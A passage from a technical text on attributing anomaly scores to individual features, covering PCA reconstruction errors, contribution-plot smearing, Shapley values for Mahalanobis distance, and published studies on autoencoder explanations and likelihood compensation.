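A residual can show that two features are inconsistent with each other, but not which one is wrong. At (1.5, −1.5), $x_2$ is also 4.5 standard deviations from its prediction, in the other direction. *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019) notes that finding the faulty values is hard even for someone who knows the true covariance matrix.

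More features can help show which of the two values is faulty. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche imagine adding five features that correlate with the first two. Suppose all seven features have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the five new values are all 1.5. If we predict each feature from the other six, $x_2$ is 6.1 standard deviations from its prediction, while each of the others is only 1.1 away. The new values are consistent with $x_1$, so $x_2$ is probably the faulty one.

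Extra features also make clean reference data harder to find. Hubert and colleagues calculate that if each value has an independent 5 percent chance of being faulty, 51 percent of rows with 14 features contain at least one fault, as do 97 percent of rows with 70 features. In the second case, discarding every row with a fault would leave only 3 percent of the rows. A newer method, cellMCD, estimates the mean and covariance matrix while selecting individual values to ignore, with a penalty for each one.

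### Token surprisal

A language model gives a similar score for text. The surprisal of a token $w_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the preceding tokens:

$$s_t = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

A token with a probability of one in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9, the same score as the extreme value in ECOD. The surprisals of all tokens add up to the negative log-probability of the whole text, even if the tokens are not independent.

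Surprisal uses only the context before a token, so it can also flag the wrong token. If someone types "ice" instead of "rice" in "the ice boiled for ten minutes", the surprisal may well be highest at "boiled", the first word that doesn't fit with "ice".

### Reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which normal data vary most. To score an input, the software projects it onto these directions and compares the result $\hat x$ with the original. If the columns of $W$ are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and the data have a mean of zero, then

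$$\hat x = Bx, \qquad B = WW^\top, \qquad e_i = (x_i - \hat x_i)^2.$$

The $e_i$ are the per-feature scores, and they sum to the total reconstruction error. An autoencoder replaces the projection with a neural network that compresses the input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, so it can model curved patterns.

It is tempting to blame the feature with the largest $e_i$, but this can be wrong even without any noise. Suppose normal data lie along the direction $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$, so $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$. The projection matrix and the matrix that gives the residuals are

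$$B = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - B = \frac15\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the true input is (0, 0) and a fault adds 5 to feature 1, the input becomes (5, 0). PCA reconstructs it as (4, 2), which leaves residuals of (1, −2) and squared errors of 1 and 4. Feature 2 is correct, yet it has four times the squared error of the faulty feature.

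The off-diagonal entries of $I - B$ cause this. Feature 1 lies close to the principal direction, so PCA treats most of the change in feature 1 as normal movement along the line. That movement would also raise feature 2, so feature 2 appears too low because it stayed at 0. Starting from another point on the line gives the same residuals, because $I - B$ maps every point on the line to zero.

With two features and one direction, it is impossible to tell from the residuals which feature is faulty. Lowering feature 2 by 2.5 instead would also leave residuals of (1, −2). A fault of any size in either feature gives feature 2 four times the squared error of feature 1.

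In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, Takeishi (2019) found the same problem when using PCA with eight principal directions on a table of car specifications with 11 features. In one test he replaced a car's weight with the highest weight in the test data, but engine size had the largest reconstruction error.

### Smearing in contribution plots

When a monitoring statistic such as the total reconstruction error crosses its limit, process engineers often draw a contribution plot, a bar chart of each sensor's part in the statistic. According to *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013), these plots are popular because they are simple and need no records of past faults. But engineers have known for decades that a fault in one sensor can raise the bars of healthy sensors, an effect they call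 smearing. Smearing tends to be stronger between sensors that correlate in normal operation, and it depends on how many principal directions the user keeps.

Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, propose asking how far the total error would fall if one feature could take its best possible value. If $c_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $I - B$, this reduction is

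$$\text{RBC}_i = \frac{(x_i - \hat x_i)^2}{c_{ii}}.$$

In the two-feature example, this gives $1/0.2 = 5$ and $4/0.8 = 5$. The tie is correct because changing either feature would put the point back on the line.

With three features, reconstruction-based contributions can find the fault. Suppose the principal direction is $(3, 1, 1)/\sqrt{11}$ and a fault adds 11 to feature 1. The residuals are (2, −3, −3), so the squared errors are 4, 9 and 9, and both healthy features look worse than the faulty one. The reconstruction-based contributions, which measure how much of the total error correcting each feature alone would remove, are 22, 9.9 and 9.9. They add up to 41.8 rather than the total error of 22, so they don't satisfy completeness.

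Alcala and Qin prove that if an input deviates from the mean only in feature $j$, no other feature has a larger reconstruction-based contribution. A fault of size $f$ in feature $j$ gives that feature a contribution of $c_{jj} f^2$ and any other feature $i$ a contribution of $c_{ij}^2 f^2 / c_{ii}$. The second can't exceed the first because the entries of any projection matrix satisfy $c_{ij}^2 \le c_{ii} c_{jj}$. Normal variation in the other features weakens this guarantee unless the fault is large.

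They also simulated 2,000 faults in a process with six sensors. The table shows how often the faulty sensor had the largest contribution, among faults that the total reconstruction error detected. $T^2$ measures how far the input moves along the principal directions, and the combined index is the sum of the total reconstruction error and $T^2$, each divided by its alarm limit.

| Statistic behind the plot | Traditional contributions | Reconstruction-based contributions |
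|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| $T^2$ | 46.8% | 57.6% |
| Combined index | 95.3% | 97.9% |

Reconstruction-based contributions did better than traditional contributions in every row, but the choice of statistic mattered more. Traditional contributions to the combined index did better than reconstruction-based contributions to the reconstruction error alone.

The guarantee holds only when a single feature is faulty. In the three-feature example, if faults add 11 to both feature 2 and feature 3, the input becomes (0, 11, 11), and the reconstruction-based contributions are 198 for feature 1 and 89.1 for each of the others. Feature 1 has the largest contribution even though it is the only feature without a fault, because raising it to 33 would make the input fit the pattern perfectly.

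Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in simulations with two faulty sensors. Ranking the sensors by the size of their z-scores identified the faults more often overall than any contribution method. Traditional contributions to the reconstruction error were right at most 7 percent of the time. Even for single faults, contribution plots beat z-scores only when the fault was small. The researchers recommend the plots only if engineers have a sound physical interpretation of the principal components.

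Other fixes use Shapley values to divide an anomaly score among the features. Takeishi divides the reconstruction error, and Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022) divide the squared Mahalanobis distance in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*.

### Features with large errors in normal operation

Some features have larger reconstruction errors than others even when nothing is wrong. Alcala and Qin warn that a fault in a feature whose error is usually small may therefore go unnoticed. Dividing each error by its usual size, as DDC does, reduces this problem. Dividing by $c_{ii}$ has the same effect if normal data vary only along the principal directions, apart from noise that is equally large in every feature.

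Sabzehi and Rollins (2024), in *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, may have run into this problem with an autoencoder for NASA's Curiosity rover. Early tests suggested that the autoencoder was strongly biased towards acceleration features. On new drives, it flagged six short stretches, and the three features with the largest errors were accelerations every time. Engineers confirmed that the rover had dropped off a rock in five of the six. To find other kinds of anomaly, Sabzehi and Rollins trained a second autoencoder without the acceleration features, and it detected events such as wheels lifting off the ground.

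### Locating faults in a cooling system

*Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (Holly, Heel and colleagues, 2022) describes using per-sensor errors to help maintenance staff find faults in industrial refrigeration. The autoencoder processed ten-minute windows from 34 sensors, plus the month, weekday and time. When the total error crossed a threshold, the software ranked the sensors by their average squared error over the window. A table compiled by three experts then linked the top sensors to components and types of failure.

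Holly and colleagues had no systematic fault records, so they tested detection against labels based mostly on experts' limits for each sensor. The better of two versions had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.49, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.56. Its alarms were on for 92 percent of the time between the start and end of an anomaly, compared with 62 percent for the labels. Steady alarms are convenient for staff, but they aren't necessarily correct. The labels marked anomalies earlier.

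The published localisation results come from the other version, which was trained on more data but had an F1 score of 0.53. Sensor 14 accounted for 48.9 percent of the total error in one anomaly and 32.2 percent in another. Both times, the table indicated the same component. In the second anomaly, five more sensors on that component had between 8 and 9 percent each. They may have recorded the same fault, or the error may have smeared onto them from sensor 14. Holly and colleagues don't report how often the top-ranked sensor was the faulty one, so the results show that the localisation was consistent, but not whether it was accurate.

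In *Human readable network troubleshooting based on anomaly detection and feature scoring*, Navarro, Huet and Rossi (2021) used 64 sets of router measurements labelled by experts to test how well simple deviation scores rank measurements. Agreement between their system's ranking and the experts' labels was as high as 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With the ranking, an engineer had to check about a quarter as many measurements as with a perfect anomaly detector that didn't rank them.

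## Dividing an anomaly score among the features

An anomaly detector takes an input $x$ and returns a number $e(x)$, so any attribution method can divide that number among the features. The resulting attributions are also per-feature anomaly scores. As with other models, they depend on how the method handles features whose values it treats as unknown.

### Independent features

Suppose a detector knows the probability density $p$ of normal data and scores an input by $-\log p(x)$, so that improbable inputs score high. One value function applies the same rule to the known features alone:

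$$v(S) = -\log p_S(x_S),$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, prove that with this value function, Shapley values tell us nothing new if the features are independent.

The proof is short. The joint density of independent features is the product of their separate densities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If $s_j = -\log p_j(x_j)$ is the score of feature $j$ on its own, then $v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} s_j$. Adding feature $i$ to any set therefore raises $v$ by exactly $s_i$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these increases, with weights that sum to 1, so

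$$\phi_i = s_i.$$

Other value functions change this only by a constant. Averaging the missing features over normal data gives $s_i$ minus its average over those data. Replacing them with their means gives $s_i$ minus its value at the mean. For a normally distributed feature, this difference is $z_i^2/2$. The proof also works for any other score that is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature.

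Computing the Shapley values directly would require a density for every subset of sensors, while computing $s_i$ requires only one density. Blum and colleagues also simulated 20 million readings from two independent sensors, with and without an attack on one of them. A test based on the Shapley value and a test based on the single-sensor score had identical error rates in every setting, as the theorem requires.

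The equality fails when features are correlated, because the amount a feature adds then depends on which features are already known. For example, adding a token to the ones before it raises $v$ by exactly the token's surprisal, so surprisals are the contributions for one ordering, from left to right. Shapley values average the contributions over all orderings, which is hard to compute with a model that only reads from left to right.

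### The squared Mahalanobis distance

For jointly normal features, $-\log p(x)$ is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Write $\delta = x - \mu$ for the deviation from the mean, $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix and $\omega_{jk}$ for the entries of its inverse. The squared distance is

$$D^2(x) = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta = \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{jk}\, \delta_j \delta_k.$$

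Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use the mean as the baseline and prove that the Shapley values are

$$\phi = \delta \circ \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \phi_j = \delta_j \sum_k \omega_{jk}\, \delta_k,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying element by element. To see why, note that replacing a feature with its mean sets its $\delta$ to zero, which removes every term containing that feature. The term $\omega_{jj}\delta_j^2$ needs only feature $j$, so $j$ gets all of it. The two terms for a pair $j, k$ add up to $2\omega_{jk}\delta_j\delta_k$ and appear only once both features are known. Whichever feature joins second adds them, so each gets half on average.

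These attributions satisfy completeness and need no sampling, because they are an intermediate step in computing $D^2$ itself.

Integrated gradients with the mean as the baseline give the same vector. The gradient of $D^2$ is $2\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so at the point $\mu + \alpha\delta$ it is $2\alpha\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Integrating this over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and multiplying elementwise by $\delta$ gives $\delta \circ \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The two methods gave different results for $x_1x_2^2$, but they match here because every interaction is a product of two deviations, which both methods split equally. Gradient × input, measured from the mean, gives twice these values and so the same ranking.

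If the features are uncorrelated, $\omega_{jj} = 1/\sigma_j^2$ and the off-diagonal entries are zero, so each feature's attribution is its squared z-score, $\phi_j = z_j^2$.

When features are correlated, an attribution can be negative. If two features have mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, the point (2, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 5, and its attributions are 6.67 and −1.67. The second attribution is negative because an above-average second value is expected when the first is high, so it makes the first value less surprising.

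Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also derive the Shapley interaction index for each pair of features, which is $2\omega_{jk}\delta_j\delta_k$, and show that larger groups have no interactions. This index distinguishes the two points from the previous section that have z-scores of the same size. It is −10 for (1.5, 1.5), which has a squared distance of 2.5, and +10 for (1.5, −1.5), which has a squared distance of 22.5.

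### Four answers for one point

For the same two features, the point $x = (2, 0)$ has a squared distance of $4/0.36 = 11.11$. For normally distributed data, statisticians often flag points whose squared distance is above the 97.5th percentile, which is 7.38 for two features, so this point counts as an outlier. Four reasonable per-feature scores give four different results for this point.

| Per-feature score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
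|---|---|---|---|
| Squared z-score | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Squared residual given the other feature | 11.11 | 7.11 | 18.22 |
| Shapley value, missing features set to the mean | 11.11 | 0 | 11.11 |
| Shapley value, each subset's own distance | 7.56 | 3.56 | 11.11 |

Each squared residual compares a feature with the value predicted from the other feature. When $x_2 = 0$, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0, so $x_1$ is off by 2. When $x_1 = 2$, the expected value of $x_2$ is 1.6, so $x_2$ is off by 1.6. Dividing the squares of these errors by the remaining variance of 0.36 gives 11.11 and 7.11. These add up to more than the total distance because both measure the same inconsistency.

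The two Shapley rows calculate the distance differently when a feature is missing. The first sets the missing feature to its mean. Doing this for feature 2 leaves the point at (2, 0), so $v(\{1\})$ is already 11.11. The last row uses only the value and variance of feature 1, so $v(\{1\}) = 4$. In both cases $v(\{2\}) = 0$.

In the last row, each ordering of the features gives one of the decompositions that quality-control statisticians name after Mason, Tracy and Young. Starting with feature 1 splits the distance into 4 for feature 1 and 7.11 for feature 2. Starting with feature 2 splits it into 0 for feature 2 and 11.11 for feature 1. The Shapley values average the two:

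$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(4 + 11.11) = 7.56, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(7.11 + 0) = 3.56.$$

Every term in such a decomposition is a squared residual, so these Shapley values can't be negative. For the point (2, 1), they are 4 and 1.

The two Shapley rows correspond to the interventional and conditional value functions. Averaging $D^2$ over missing values drawn independently of the known ones gives the third row with 1 subtracted from each attribution. If the features are jointly normal, drawing the missing values conditionally on the known ones gives the fourth row, again with 1 subtracted from each attribution.

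The most useful row depends on the fault. If the true values were (0, 0) and sensor 1 jumped to 2, the third row correctly attributes the score to sensor 1. But the true values could also have been (2, 1.6), with sensor 2 stuck at its mean of 0. The reading would be the same, so the third row would attribute none of the score to the broken sensor. A feature at its mean always gets zero under this method, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

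No score can determine from this reading alone which sensor is faulty, but one may be more likely to be faulty than the other. Suppose both sensors fail equally often and a failed sensor is equally likely to show any value in a wide range. Then sensor 1 is about seven times as likely to be the faulty one, because a true value of 0 for feature 2 is about seven times as probable as a true value of 2 for feature 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 2, which in this example is half the difference between the squared residuals. The ratio of the Shapley values in the last row is only about two to one, so they don't give the odds that a sensor is faulty.

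### Blaming a healthy sensor

Blum and colleagues also simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only sensor 2 by adding a constant to its readings. As the constant grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged sensor 1 approached 1. The test based on sensor 1's own score kept the same false-alarm rate because it does not use sensor 2's reading.

The formulas above explain this result. If sensor 1 is at its mean and sensor 2 is $a$ standard deviations from its mean, the Shapley values based on each subset's own distance are $0.89a^2$ and $1.89a^2$. (With $-\log p$ as the score, they are half as large, plus constants.) The healthy sensor's Shapley value grows without limit as $a$ increases, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold. This is a form of the smearing that engineers see in contribution plots.

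However, the faulty sensor still gets more than twice as much as the healthy one, so ranking the sensors would usually identify the faulty one. The experiment is a strong argument against comparing each Shapley value with its own fixed threshold, but a weaker one against using the values to rank sensors. The single-sensor test has a weakness too, since it misses points like (1.5, −1.5), where only the combination is unusual.

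Setting missing features to the mean reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the healthy sensor reads −1 and the faulty one reads 10, the attributions are 25 and 300. The healthy sensor's share is small, but 25 would look alarming on its own.

### Do Shapley values find planted faults?

Takeishi's car test from the previous section shows how much Shapley values can improve on raw reconstruction errors. For each of 87 cars, he replaced each of the 11 features in turn with its highest value in the test data, making 957 trials. He then repeated the test with the lowest values. The value function was the expected reconstruction error given the known features, which probabilistic PCA can compute exactly. He estimated the Shapley values by sampling orderings of the features.

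| Altered feature ranked | Replaced by | Raw reconstruction error | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Highest value | 31.6% | 48.4% |
| In the top three | Highest value | 60.5% | 80.1% |
| First | Lowest value | 27.1% | 48.4% |
| In the top three | Lowest value | 47.1% | 71.0% |

A random ranking would put the altered feature first 9 percent of the time. Shapley values did clearly better than raw errors but still missed the altered feature more than half the time. Some misses were unavoidable, because the alteration had no effect on a car that already had the highest value. Takeishi didn't compare either method with z-scores, which might have been good at finding a value moved to the end of its range.

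He also compared raw errors with Shapley values on ten anomaly detection datasets. For a typical feature, the correlation between the two across test inputs was above 0.9 on four datasets and between 0.75 and 0.89 on the other six. Raw errors are therefore often a fair substitute for Shapley values in tracking one feature over time. These correlations don't show whether the two scores would rank the same feature first for a given input.

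Shapley values can also attribute most of a PCA score to the wrong feature. The formula of Mayrhofer and Filzmoser holds for any score of the same quadratic form, including PCA's reconstruction error, with $I - B$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the earlier example, normal data had $x_1$ equal to twice $x_2$, and a fault added 5 to feature 1. If the input was (0, 0) before the fault, the attributions are (5, 0), which is correct. If it was (−4, −2), the faulty input is (1, −2) and the attributions are (1, 4). Feature 2 gets most of the score, although it has no fault, because the fault moved feature 1 close to its mean.

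Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, propose a value function designed for anomaly scores. It is the lowest score the detector can give if the known features keep their values and the others may change:

$$v(S) = \min_{y\,:\,y_S = x_S} e(y),$$

with $y$ restricted to a neighbourhood of $x$. If changing only the other features can bring the score back to normal, the features in $S$ are not anomalous by themselves.

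For the squared Mahalanobis distance, this value function matches the last row of the four-way table if the neighbourhood restriction is dropped. The total distance is the distance of the known features alone plus a term for how far the other features lie from their predicted values. Setting the other features to their predicted values makes that term zero, so the minimum is the distance of the known features alone.

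Other detectors need numerical optimisation, and running it for all $2^d$ subsets would take too long. Takeishi and Kawahara run the optimisation only for the empty set and for each single feature, and average those solutions to fill in the missing features for larger sets. They add a small penalty for moving far from $x$, then estimate the Shapley values with the same kind of regression that KernelSHAP uses.

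The tests covered six datasets and four detectors. Each test altered one feature of a normal row by adding noise of one to two standard deviations, or by flipping the value if the feature was binary. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the altered feature's position in the ranking. A score of 1 means the altered feature always ranked first. A Gaussian mixture is a density made of several normal distributions, and a variational autoencoder is a probabilistic version of an autoencoder.

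| Dataset (features) and detector | Detector's own per-feature score | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Lowest-score Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6), Gaussian mixture | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusion (10), Gaussian mixture | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Musk (166), Gaussian mixture | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Musk (166), variational autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
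| Arrhythmia (274), variational autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The new method was best or tied for best in 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. In the 12 combinations where simple per-feature scores were available, it beat them in six, lost in five and tied in one. Its wins were often much larger than its losses, as on Musk with the Gaussian mixture, but the network intrusion result is an exception. The choice of detector also mattered a lot. On Arrhythmia, with a detector that combines an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture, no method scored above 0.19.

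KernelSHAP's weak results are probably due in large part to its reference distribution. It filled in missing values from eight cluster centres of the training data. When it used the eight training rows nearest to the input instead, its score on Musk with the Gaussian mixture rose from 0.25 to 0.84.

Nobody knew which features caused the real anomalies, so Takeishi and Kawahara treated the features that differed most between normal and anomalous rows as the correct answer. This gave every anomaly in a dataset the same answer, although different anomalies may have different causes. The results on real anomalies were less consistent.

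### Explaining what an autoencoder expected

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, first tried using SHAP to explain an autoencoder's total reconstruction error. They found that the features with the highest SHAP values were mostly those with the highest reconstruction errors. They therefore picked out the features with the highest errors first, then used SHAP to explain why the autoencoder reconstructed those features badly.

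One method for autoencoders sorts the features by reconstruction error and keeps the top ones until they cover a chosen share of the total error, such as 80 percent. It then uses KernelSHAP to attribute the reconstructed value of each of these features to the other features. A feature contributes to the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction away from the actual value, and offsets the anomaly if it pushed the reconstruction towards that value.

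Their example is a large painkiller prescription for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses. The autoencoder predicted a much smaller amount. His age, his medical history and a prescription only five days earlier lowered the prediction, so they contributed to the anomaly. A recent car accident raised it and offset part of the anomaly. These facts provide the context that makes the amount surprising, though they need not be unusual or wrong themselves. A plain bar chart of errors wouldn't show this context.

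Antwarg and colleagues gave experts at a car manufacturer the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 warranty claims, along with the explanations. In over 85 percent of the claims, the first one to three features explained the anomaly, and the four experts they interviewed found the explanations helpful. The study had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Another test used synthetic data in which $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$ and $x_6 = x_3 + x_4$, with $x_5$ or $x_6$ corrupted in 5,000 rows. The autoencoders were built by hand to encode these relationships. The method found the expected set of features in all but seven rows, and in every row with more background data. For a fault in $x_5$, the expected set was $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$ together, so the test shows that the method finds the broken relationship, but not that it can tell which of the three values is wrong.

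In another test, they replaced one feature's values with random noise before training the autoencoder and checked how often that feature appeared in explanations. On credit card and network intrusion data, SHAP ranked the noise feature significantly lower than LIME did.

The last test replaced the values that supposedly explained an anomaly and measured how far the anomaly score fell. For 400 credit card anomalies, replacement with the mean had these effects:

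| Values replaced | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | – |
| Feature with the largest error only | 0.0197 | 22% |
| Features chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 25% |
| Random features | 0.0181 | 28% |
| Features chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 31% |

SHAP did best, but random features came close and did better than LIME, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on choosing the right features. On the network data, replacing the features SHAP chose with their means raised the average score from 0.0005 to 0.0006. Replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstructed values lowered it to 0.0003.

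### A nearby baseline and labels from technicians

The mean of the data is not always a sensible example of normal behaviour, since a machine that is either heating or cooling may never be in the average state. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) therefore collects normal examples from each cluster of the data and applies integrated gradients from the example nearest to the anomaly. That example requires the smallest change and gives the technician a normal case to compare with the anomaly.

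With a nearby baseline, feature 2 in the two-feature example also no longer gets zero attribution just because it is at its mean. For the point (2, 0), the nearest point with two equal readings is (1, 1), which has a squared distance of only 1.11. Integrated gradients from there give attributions of 6.11 and 3.89. However, an anomaly halfway between two clusters can get very different attributions depending on which baseline is slightly closer. Sipple and Youssef give an example in which all the attribution moves from one feature to the other.

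Sipple and Youssef tested the method on real faults, including 406 anomalous readings from a ventilation unit with 12 features and a fuel pressure failure in an aircraft engine. Expert technicians marked the features relevant for diagnosing each fault, and each of $n$ relevant features got a target share of $1/n$. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between these targets and the attributions. Sipple and Youssef report significantly lower errors for integrated gradients than for SHAP and LIME.

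Labels from technicians are rare in this field and more convincing than planted noise, but two faulty machines are a small sample. The measure also favors attributions that divide the score equally among the relevant features, not just those that identify the right ones. If two of 12 features are relevant, an attribution of 0.9 and 0.1 to exactly those two has an error of 0.067, only slightly better than the 0.083 for an explanation that gives every feature zero.

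The labels also mark symptoms that are useful for diagnosis, which may not include the broken part. In the ventilation unit, a temperature sensor was failing intermittently, and the visible symptom was airflow far above its target. Attributing the anomaly to airflow could help a technician diagnose the fault even though the airflow sensor was working.

### Attributions built into the detector

Explaining a detector's score afterwards can take thousands of runs of the detector per input. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) describes WAND, a detector whose calculations already contain an attribution. WAND projects the data onto about 1,000 random directions, plus one for each feature, and measures how far each input lies outside the range expected of normal data along each one. The directions in which an input stands out are called its witnesses.

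If $\gamma_k$ is the contribution of direction $u_k$ to the input's score and $m_j$ is the median of feature $j$, the attribution is

$$a_j = \sum_k \gamma_k\, |u_{kj}|\, |x_j - m_j|.$$

A feature gets a large attribution if it is far from its median and has a large weight in the directions that expose the anomaly. Diop also tests a version based on the gradient of the score. In both versions, a feature exactly at its median gets zero, so the attributions miss a sensor stuck at a typical value.

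In the first test, Diop altered a known set of features in simulated, strongly correlated data. Some anomalies shifted each of these features independently, while others broke the correlations but left each value nearly ordinary. The table shows the AUROC for ranking the altered features above the rest. The last column shows scores from a separate test on 33 real datasets. These scores combine deletion and insertion curves and can range from −1 to 1.

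| Method | Independent shifts | Broken correlations | Deletion and insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, witnesses | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 |
| WAND, gradient | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| ECOD's own scores | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 |
| SHAP applied to WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 |
| LIME applied to WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 |

SHAP needed 9,745 runs of the detector and about 230 milliseconds per explanation, while the witness attribution needed no extra runs and took 0.04 milliseconds. A built-in attribution can apparently be at least as good as SHAP with far less computation, but these results come from one researcher testing his own detector. The deletion and insertion test may also favour WAND, because it replaces features with their medians, which WAND's attributions also use as reference values.

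ECOD's single-feature scores did almost as well as WAND on independent shifts, which is consistent with the independence theorem. Broken correlations were much harder for every method. WAND detected these anomalies well, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.53 for ECOD, but it was much worse at identifying the features responsible, with its attributions reaching 0.68 at best.

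## Explaining a prediction and explaining a deviation

The detectors in the last two sections score an input by itself. Anomalies also appear when a measured value differs from a model's prediction. Suppose the pump model from the first section predicts 310 micrometres of wear and an inspection finds 360. The engineer wants to know which features are responsible for the 50-micrometre gap.

An attribution of the prediction doesn't explain the deviation, because it doesn't depend on the measurement. With the mean of the data as the baseline, humidity gets 0 and bearing temperature gets 10, and these numbers would be the same if the inspection had found 260. If the bearing had been at its mean of 60 °C, both attributions would be 0, however far the measurement was from the prediction.

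### Why the measured value drops out

Idé and Abe (2023) prove in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same attributions whether they explain the prediction $f(x)$ or the deviation $f(x) - y$, where $y$ is the measured value. They call these methods deviation-agnostic.

Integrated gradients depends on the function it explains only through the derivatives along the line from the baseline to the observation. If that function is $F(x, y) = f(x) - y$, then $\partial F / \partial x_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ at every point of the line, because the term $y$ doesn't contain $x_i$. Each feature therefore gets the same attribution for $F$ as for $f$.

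This doesn't violate completeness. If the baseline also has a measured value $y'$, then $F$ changes by $f(x) - f(x') - (y - y')$ between the baseline and the observation. The feature attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and the rest, $-(y - y')$, is attributed to $y$.

A Shapley value averages differences $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, so subtracting the same $y$ from both terms of each difference leaves the value unchanged. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, so subtracting $y$ from all of them changes only the intercept.

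The Shapley proof assumes that the missing features are drawn without conditioning on $y$. A value function that conditioned on $y$ as well as the known features would fill in different values for a measured wear of 260 than for 360, so the attributions would depend on $y$.

### Scores that keep the measured value

A more important limit is that the theorems are about $f$ and $f - y$, while an anomaly score is usually something else. Idé and Abe themselves score an observation by $-\ln p(y \mid x)$. If the model's errors are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, this is $(f(x) - y)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The derivative of the squared error is

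$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \big(f(x) - y\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which still contains $y$. For a linear model, integrated gradients of the squared error, with $y$ held fixed, come to

$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\big(f(x) + f(x') - 2y\big).$$

The table applies this to the pump's bearing temperature. Humidity gets 0 in every column because the model ignores it. The last column is the change in temperature that would make the prediction equal the measurement.

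| Measured wear | Attribution of $f$ or $f - y$ | Attribution of the squared error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 10 | 900 | −10 °C |
| 310 | 10 | −100 | 0 °C |
| 360 | 10 | −1,100 | +10 °C |

The squared-error attributions do depend on the measurement, so the theorems don't undermine the methods in the previous section that divide an anomaly score among the features. But the attributions can be hard to use. For a measured wear of 360, their total is negative even though the prediction is off by 50, because the baseline prediction of 300 would have been off by 60. They correctly show that the warm bearing reduced the error, but they don't help an engineer find where the remaining error came from.

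The awkwardness arises because the measurement is already surprising at the baseline. If the model's prediction there were exactly $y$, the baseline error would be zero and the attributions would add up to the whole squared error. Idé and Abe instead recommend looking for a point where the prediction is almost $y$ and using the distance to it as the explanation.

### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, look for a small correction $\delta$ to the input that would make the measured value likely. With normally distributed errors, the correction minimises

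$$\frac{\big(y - f(x + \delta)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

The first term is small when the model's prediction for the corrected input is close to $y$. The other two terms keep the correction small, and the last one also sets many of the $\delta_i$ to exactly zero. Each $\delta_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The user sets $\lambda$ and $\nu$, normally after rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1.

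With one feature and very small penalties, $\delta$ is the horizontal distance from the observation to the model's curve, whereas the usual deviation is the vertical distance. For a measured wear of 360, the horizontal distance is the 10 °C in the table. Now suppose $\sigma$ is 10 micrometres, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$. One standard deviation of temperature is 4 °C, which changes the predicted wear by 20 micrometres, so the best correction is 2.2 standard deviations, or 8.8 °C. At 70.8 °C the model would predict 354, close enough to 360 that a larger correction would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error term.

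Idé and colleagues illustrate the difference from older methods using a function shaped like a Mexican hat, which falls from a central peak to a ring-shaped trough. They compared two measured values at the same point on the slope, one above the surface and one below it. LIME gave a coefficient of −0.29 for both, even when applied to $f - y$. The likelihood compensation changed sign, because the high measurement would fit the surface better nearer the peak and the low one would fit better further out.

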